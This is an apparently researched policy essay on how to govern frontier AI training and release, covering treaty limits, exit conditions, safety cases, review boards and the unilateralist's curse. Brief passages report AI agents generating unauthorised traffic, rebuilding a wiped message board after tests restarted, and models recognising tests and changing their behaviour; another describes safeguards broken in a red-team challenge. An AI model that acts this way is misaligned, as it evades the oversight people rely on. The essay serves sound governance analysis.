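Under Article XIII, the technical body could test models trained within the limits to check whether the limits were still low enough. It would also look for new ways to get better performance from old models. The results would inform any change in the limits but would not require one. If waiting posed a security risk, the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

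Keeping the existing limit when governments disagree is less cautious here than it would normally be, because a fixed number of operations can train a more capable model each year. If some research evaded the restrictions and one government refused to lower the limit, the ban would gradually weaken. It would be safer to keep an emergency reduction in force until both governments agreed to lift it.

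Larger changes would need an amendment, which would also require consensus on the council. The other members could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. A country could leave with 12 months' notice if it first gave up or disabled its large chip clusters. If a government or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose economic sanctions and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes on its data centres.

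### How a limit would end

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse exist. They also want a cautious, globally monitored development project in place. They leave the details open.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July, takes up this neglected part of the problem. None of the arms control and environmental treaties it surveys has specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most set out only how a dissatisfied country can leave. Finke considers seven approaches for AI:

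| Approach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| No exit condition | The limits could outlast the danger |
| A fixed end date | Developers could prepare to race on the day the limits expire |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Countries may dispute a withdrawal, as they did when North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty |
| Enough progress on safety and society's defences | Nobody has agreed how to measure it |
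| Conditions written during the agreement | The members still have to agree on them later |
| No serious AI incidents | Safety under the limits is weak evidence of safety without them, and someone could cause an incident to keep the limits in place |
| A single global AI project | It would need exceptional cooperation, and a country whose membership was required could block the exit |

Finke considers safety progress the most accurate guide to the danger, but the available ways to measure it are immature. One option is to require mathematical proof that a system cannot produce harmful output, but many developers consider such a proof unachievable. Another is to require an explanation of a model's outputs in concepts people can understand, but researchers have not agreed on how to test whether such an explanation is complete.

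Testing a model's safeguards by attacking them is more practical, but a model can pass and still be unsafe. Finke describes work by Zou and colleagues (2025), whose testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system produce harmful output. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

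Members could instead ask a council of experts whether it was safe to relax the limits. Finke expects governments to resist giving such a council the final say, because they may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts, or accept more or less risk.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could also withdraw with four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a large AI data centre. Otherwise a country outside the agreement might catch up before the members could respond.

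Governments would probably find this easier to sign than the MIRI draft. But a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the limits to expire. Finke suggests that only some members might need to agree to move to the next phase. It would also help to continue the limits automatically for a fixed period while members negotiated.

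### Proposals from inside the industry

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Asking for the means to slow down is a smaller request than asking for a pause.

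Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, responded with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. It would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems do AI research. Federal evaluators could ask companies how much of that work is completed without human review. The bill sets no limit on training, but officials would need this information to enforce one.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic promised to accept the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Amodei later proposed legislation on the pace of development, and that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six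 weeks. The company said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

OpenAI wants developers to justify their training runs in writing. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the use of safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

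On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour, which makes AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

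A Chinese press account by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving training runs. It requires a safety case that covers the model's alignment training, the isolated environment it runs in, and how its actions are monitored. A member of another team then looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time.

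The individual vetoes and the dissenting report are strengths. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg wanted a similar contest between teams over the safety of colliders. But every reviewer with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company can rewrite the guidelines. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the plan would be enough but thought full implementation would be "miles ahead of where we are today". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to customers.

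| Part | Superintelligence statement | MIRI draft treaty | OpenAI's training guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Development of superintelligence | Computation above a set amount | A frontier reinforcement learning run |
| Evidence | Expert agreement and public support | Training code, data and planned computation | A safety case and a dissenting report |
| Decider | Nobody named | The US and Chinese governments | OpenAI's senior leaders, each with a veto |
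| Default | Development waits | The run waits | The run waits |
| Sanction | None | Economic sanctions, then force | None outside the company |
| Exit | Both conditions met | Agreement between the two governments | An approved safety case |

Around the start of December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each limit. For the first limit, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. The limits could rise as safety methods improved.

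OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that always gave the correct next word a one in ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. Developers can measure perplexity during training, so it can help them decide when to stop. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits.

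### Whether existing scientific bodies could certify a condition

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, is one of two international bodies that already assess the science of AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. They report once a year, and their mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. The United States voted against the members' appointment in February 2026.

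The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. About 100 experts, led by Bengio, review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. They do not recommend particular policies. About 30 governments and several international organisations nominated advisers to the project. The experts published their second full report in February 2026.

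Neither body could certify that a training run is safe. They have no right to inspect unreleased models or training plans, and a yearly report comes too late for a decision due in weeks. They could help with the consensus condition by reporting how far experts agree and what they still dispute, but governments would still have to decide how much agreement was enough. Bengio's support for the prohibition could also complicate his role. Critics would be quick to question an announcement from him that the condition had not been met, although his earlier caution would make the opposite finding more credible.

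According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its members would presumably know more about current training methods than the UN panel, but companies should not certify their own compliance. The commission on heritable genome editing proposed a better model, in which an international panel would judge the evidence and governments would decide. A similar panel for AI would need access to the companies' records and a deadline for each review.

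### Objections to a halt

Critics can fairly say that nobody should agree to a prohibition with undefined exit conditions. Finke answers with the example of the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before they agreed on specific measures. For AI, the limits would start at once and the members would write the exit conditions later. This is reasonable for a few years if the members fund the research and set a date for the proposals, but it is much harder to defend for decades.

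A halt could also let countries that did not join take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years, so Scher and colleagues want the treaty to cover the whole world. OpenAI argues that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones.

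The hardest case is a government that refuses to join and ignores sanctions. The MIRI draft permits military strikes, but a strike on a nuclear power's data centre could start a catastrophic war. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is that high may accept the danger of enforcement, but someone who puts it at one in 10,000 probably won't.

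Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place indefinitely, and whichever was behind might want to. Finke's plan has the opposite weakness, because one impatient government could end it. If a mistake could be irreversible, an agreement that is too hard to end is safer than one that is too easy to end. Governments that refuse to relax it should at least have to publish their reasons and answer the scientific panel's findings.

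People lose more the longer a halt lasts. Scher and colleagues would keep current models available and allow specialised systems, but more capable general models might also speed up medical research, so people could die because of a delay. This loss is worth accepting only if researchers use the time to make AI safer, and many of them study safety by experimenting on the most capable models. A halt could therefore slow the safety work needed to end it, unless the technical body used its power to allow exceptions for that research.

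Some researchers hope that AI will solve the alignment problem, which would make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. OpenAI is more optimistic about using AI in research, but it also says that nobody should let AI systems build their successors without human direction "unless and until it can be done safely".

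## What the cases share and where they differ

OpenAI's leaders can veto a training run, but they can also rewrite the guidelines that give them the veto. Many of the older gates have similar weaknesses. The table shows one gate from each of the nine cases.

| Case | Trigger | Evidence | Decider | Default | Sanction | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle colliders | Public alarm, later custom | Physicists' calculations | The laboratory | Proceeds | None | None |
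| Recombinant DNA, 1976 guidelines | Use of the technique with NIH money | Containment plans | NIH's director | Waits | Loss of grants | Public procedure for changes (from 1978) |
| Dangerous pathogens, 2026 US policy | The scientist's own statement about the work | Risk-benefit assessment | The funding agency | Waits | Loss of grants, exclusion for up to five years | Review every four years |
| Embryo editing, 2020 commission | A plan to start a pregnancy | Laboratory results | Each country's regulator | Waits | Left to each country | Further review before wider use |
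| AI companies' conditions | The company's own capability tests | The company's reports | The company's leaders | Waits at OpenAI; no general promise at Anthropic | None in the policies; possible fines in California | The company rewrites the policy |
| Open weights, gpt-oss | A plan to publish | Tests of altered copies | The developer | Weights stay private | None | The developer tests again |
| White House review, June order | A classified hacking score | Classified tests | The developer, on paper | Proceeds | None in the order; export controls in practice | None stated |
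| Laws allowing refusal, FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Private verifiers' reports | The Commerce Secretary | Proceeds | Up to $10 million a day | Orders lapse unless renewed |
| Limits on training, MIRI draft treaty | Computation above a limit | Code, data and plans | The US and Chinese governments | Waits | Economic sanctions, then force | Both governments agree |

The heaviest penalties are in the last two rows, which are only proposals. A technology's builder faces little or no penalty for skipping the review when it also decides whether to go ahead. The biology rules have real penalties, but mostly for people who want federal grants.

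### Reviewers close to the project

Reviewers close to a project miss risks, especially outside their own field. NIH's committee knew laboratory containment well, but it copied its only sentence on how engineered bacteria might disperse almost word for word from the applicants. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking when Mythos Preview became unusually good at it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) adds an example from aviation. The US regulator let Boeing check much of its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

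Several cases count against the claim. Paul Berg and Kate Adamala gave up or postponed their own experiments before any outsider asked them to. A CERN physicist helped close a gap in the laboratory's safety argument about black holes. Outsiders also make mistakes. The US biosecurity board's first advice on the bird flu papers rested partly on a misunderstanding that specialists later corrected.

Most of these exceptions happened early in a project, when scientists had less to lose by stopping. Insiders find it harder to stop once they have built the machine or finished the product, although Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models in 2026. A sensible review would therefore draw on insiders' knowledge but leave the decision to someone else.

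Anthropic's draft bill would only partly remove a paid evaluator's reason to be lenient. It would bar developers from tying payment to the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, but an evaluator might still want another contract.

### Who applies the trigger

The 2017 framework for dangerous pathogens is the best evidence that few projects are sent for review when an interested party decides which ones meet the trigger. Funding agencies reportedly referred only three projects for review in several years, though the government's advisers had wanted few reviews.

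The AI companies are a partial counterexample. OpenAI rated its model Critical, and Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection. But each company expected to release its model once the safeguards were ready, so a high rating meant more work and perhaps some delay. A funding agency that referred a proposal, by contrast, risked a recommendation against the whole project. People may be more willing to apply a trigger honestly when it leads to extra precautions than when it could lead to a refusal.

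Developers and officials have less room to quietly narrow a trigger that anyone can measure. The 2025 Senate bill on testing by the Department of Energy would cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that Congress would have to approve a new definition. That requirement would prevent developers and officials from narrowing the trigger quietly, but also from widening it quickly to catch smaller models.

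### Conditions that nobody can certify

In 2015 geneticists made "broad societal consensus" a condition for editing embryos but appointed nobody to judge whether it existed, and He Jiankui went ahead within three years. A panel might not have stopped him, since he worked in secret and plainly failed to meet the condition. The lack of a panel explains the disputes over the condition better than it explains his breach. People can similarly argue about when OpenAI's duty to halt work on Astra began, or who would lift the proposed prohibition on superintelligence.

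The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA held without anyone to certify that a condition had been met, which counts against the claim that a pause needs such a certifier. But it lasted only months and covered few experiments, and the inventors of the technique had signed the letter calling for it. Scientists also seem to be respecting the appeal not to build mirror bacteria, but this is weaker evidence because nobody can build them yet.

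Under NIH's guidelines, some experiments had to wait until the committee approved a sufficiently weak strain of bacteria. The wait was frustrating, but having a certifying body meant that scientists knew what they were waiting for and who would announce it.

### How restrictions end

The NIH guidelines also support the idea that gates last longer when the rules for relaxing them are stated. NIH often revised the guidelines through a public procedure, and they still apply to laboratory work after fifty years. Anthropic said little about how it might relax its pledge to pause, and replaced the pledge after less than two and a half years.

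Other restrictions have lasted without stated conditions for ending them. Congress has kept its budget clause against embryo-editing trials for years without saying what evidence would lead it to drop the clause. Physicists have kept reviewing colliders by custom. Lasting a long time is a poor measure of success, because a review requirement may survive by being gradually relaxed. NIH was probably right to relax its requirements, since the evidence on its laboratory strain was good.

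An exit rule also gives people a reason to produce the evidence needed to lift a restriction. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under a permanent ban, a developer that found a safe method would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law, without knowing what proof Congress would accept.

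Nine cases cannot prove any of these claims. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and warned that so few cases can suggest patterns but not causes. In that sample, the most capable systems also had the weakest institutions, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Comparing biology with AI raises the same difficulty, because the AI gates are newer and also cover a different technology.

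### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate that when many people can each act alone, the one with the most optimistic judgement decides for everyone.

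Nobody has to be selfish for this to happen. Suppose *N* developers each have a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful release to be safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them releases is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With twenty developers, it is about 88 per cent.

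A shared approval process replaces the separate decisions with one, but it creates the opposite danger of blocking good releases if any member has a veto. If each of five reviewers independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a good release harmful, at least one will block it about 41 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues point to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution that the others support.

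The next table compares four rules. It uses the payoffs from the first worked example, in which a release is worth +100 with probability 0.9 and −500 with probability 0.1. It assumes that review causes no delay and that each reviewer rejects 10 per cent of good releases and approves 10 per cent of bad ones.

| Rule | A harmful release goes ahead | A good release is blocked | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
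| Any one of five may release | 41% | Almost never | 69.5 |
| One reviewer decides for all | 10% | 10% | 76.0 |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% | 88.8 |
| All five must agree | Almost never | 41% | 53.1 |

With these figures, majority voting is best, and giving everyone a veto is worse than having no gate. The veto is better than no gate only if a harmful release would cause a loss of more than 900, and better than majority voting only if the loss would exceed about 42,000, more than 400 times the benefit of a good release. Someone who believes superintelligence risks human extinction could accept a figure that high, which makes the two vetoes in the MIRI draft easier to understand. For most hosted models, giving everyone a veto would be excessive.

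The advantage of voting depends on reviewers making their errors independently. If all five reviewers rely on the same flawed test, they will be wrong together 10 per cent of the time under any of the four rules. A board that reads only the developer's own results therefore gains little from having five members.

Who votes also matters. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who gave up that ability because they thought using it would be wrong. For example, a vote on mirror bacteria among the laboratories still trying to build them would exclude Adamala. For the same reason, a vote among frontier AI developers would favour going ahead.

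National rules can solve the problem within a country, but the same problem then arises between countries, because the most optimistic government decides for all of them. The gene drive decision leaves this danger in place, and an American law on open weights would too.

Without a shared approval process, a careful developer can demand a larger margin of safety. In one version of the model, the true value of the act and the errors in judging it both have a standard deviation of 1. Each of two independent actors should then go ahead only if the benefit appears to exceed 0.54, and each of four only if it appears to exceed 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, likewise argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent. But a company racing its rivals is unlikely to apply the larger margin reliably.

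One objection to requiring approval is that people who acted alone have sometimes done good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have disagreed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt whether more conformity would have improved the past. They reply that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that it may have helped in the past because societies were too deferential to authority. The objection is a weak argument for letting AI developers decide alone, because they are under strong commercial pressure to go ahead, but a better one for protecting employees who expose a danger.

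### What AI changes

A mistake with AI weights is harder to contain than most mistakes in biology, because anyone can copy published weights at almost no cost, while growing a dangerous organism takes skill and laboratory equipment.

New models also appear within months. NIH took 16 months after Asilomar to issue its guidelines, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after the first Astra. Biologists could keep learning about the same laboratory strain for years, but evidence about one AI model is less useful for judging the next, which may have abilities the first lacked.

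Brookhaven and CERN also had rivals and wanted to make discoveries first, but neither would have lost customers or a stock market listing by waiting. Among the biological cases, the embryo-editing start-ups are the closest parallel to AI companies.

An AI model can also do harm before anyone decides to release it, just as a pathogen can escape from a laboratory. In the incidents that led to the Hugging Face break-in, Rosenbacke and colleagues report, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its importance until an audit in July. After the company wiped a message board that its agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

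The last difference is that recent AI models can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. Bacteria cannot, and nothing else in the older cases is really comparable. Rost contrasts these models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, so forcing the company to disclose it would largely solve the problem. Rost argues that for a model that recognises tests, even full access to the weights and training logs is not enough.

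### Two designs for the power to refuse

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that outsiders can warn AI companies but cannot stop them. They want every developer to say publicly who inside the company can refuse a decision, who outside checks it and with what power, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. To answer adequately, a developer has to name a person, a date and a number. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested, or admit that there has been none.

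They would then place an independent supervisor in each laboratory, paid from a fund that all the laboratories share. The supervisor could stop very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and agents working outside a secure test environment. Each laboratory would publish how long it took to build a model and how long outsiders took to review it, and would say in advance what a review must complete before the next major step.

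This design improves on the company policies in the comparison table. Someone outside the company, whom the company does not directly pay, makes the decision. Waiting is also the default, because a review must be completed first. The sanction is much weaker because the supervisor's authority comes from a contract, and a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw. The stops would bind only after enough laboratories had signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting oversight will need a law.

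They also concede that an unused power may achieve little. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore propose recording a supervisor's decisions not to act, which would help with inaction, the failure courts find hardest to correct. Their fifty historical examples illustrate the idea but do not show that it would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review.

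*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) addresses military and surveillance uses of AI research. Its example is a university committee of three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. Five of the eight could veto the transfer or use of a technology for a purpose named in advance, such as weapons without meaningful human control. The committee would have 30 days, researchers could appeal, and the committee would revisit each veto every year.

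The trigger for review is better than the one for pathogen research because any faculty member or outside community representative could start a review. It is also clear how a review ends. Blocking a transfer takes five votes, so no one person within a university can veto or release it alone, although another university could still go ahead. The default is less cautious, since a four-to-four split would let the transfer proceed.

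The main gap concerns irreversible releases. Sahoo and colleagues want the veto to cover transfer and deployment but leave publication free. That distinction works for a paper about a method but not for model weights, because publishing weights transfers the model to everyone. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing a model from a website does not stop people from sharing copies.

Their mathematical model adds little to the case. With six actors and no veto, its default figures make about 13 per cent of responsibility enforceable. With a veto, the model sets the figure at 100 per cent, which assumes that the veto works. The ethics boards that must approve medical research on people before it starts offer better support, but Sahoo and colleagues note that these boards do not judge harm to outsiders or later uses of the results.

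### Two invented decisions

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that it has hosted for three months without serious incidents. The model is close to being able to help a skilled hacker break into well-defended systems. Another developer wants to train a model with ten times as much computation as it has used for any earlier model, and would host it without publishing the weights. The table gives a possible gate for each.

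| Part | Publishing the weights | The larger training run |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Outside testers find that the model passes a public capability score | The run exceeds a published amount of computation, or the unfinished model passes the capability score |
| Evidence | Attacks using copies without safeguards; estimates of who could get a similar model elsewhere | A safety case, a dissenting report, a finished review of the last model, and tests during training |
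| Decider | A public board of five, by majority | An outside supervisor, with appeal to the board |
| Default | The weights stay private | The run waits at the start and at each checkpoint |
| Sanction | Court orders before publication, large fines afterwards | Fines and loss of access to large computing clusters |
| Exit | A new hearing every six months, or sooner if a similar model appears | Each approval opens the next stage; the board revises the limits yearly in public |

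Three months of hosted use is useful but insufficient evidence for releasing the weights, because the provider could block abusive users during that time. The board should appoint the testers who attack the altered copies, so that its members do not all rely on the developer's tests.

The board also needs to know whom a refusal would delay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups would take to find a substitute. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After a year, about 39 per cent of sophisticated attackers and 50 per cent of ordinary defenders would still have no substitute, so withholding the weights would hold back a larger share of the defenders. It would also hold back nearly all unskilled attackers, which could justify the refusal. These rates are illustrative, not measured, so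 the board would have to estimate its own.

The board could instead give selected defenders early access. In Commey's model, this helps only if they finish their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

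With Commey's rate for attackers and a four-month head start, the chance is about 65 per cent if defenders need three months on average, and 42 per cent if they need six. Before setting the date, the board should therefore ask how quickly defenders can act.

The weights should stay private if the review is late, but the board should get only one extension before it has to decide. A bill introduced in November 2026 has the opposite default. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a powerful model, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

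The sanction is the weakest part of this approval process. A fine cannot recall published weights, and a foreign developer could release an equally capable model without going before the board. A foreign release would be a reason to hold a new hearing, but not to approve the domestic developer's release automatically, since a second dangerous model can still add to the harm.

The gate can make better use of stages for the larger training run, because the developer can stop the run and delete the model if thieves have not copied it. Strict security therefore has to be in place from the first day. Four week-long checkpoints would add four weeks to the run, during which the developer could use the chips for other work. The supervisor should also refuse to start the run while serious questions remain open in the review of the previous model.

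The evidence is the weakest part of the training gate. Nobody can test the model before it exists, and once partly trained it may recognise the tests. The supervisor should give good test results less weight than the limits on what the model can reach, and should watch how the model behaves during ordinary work. If the developer could not contain the model if it misbehaved, the supervisor should refuse the next stage, however good its test results.
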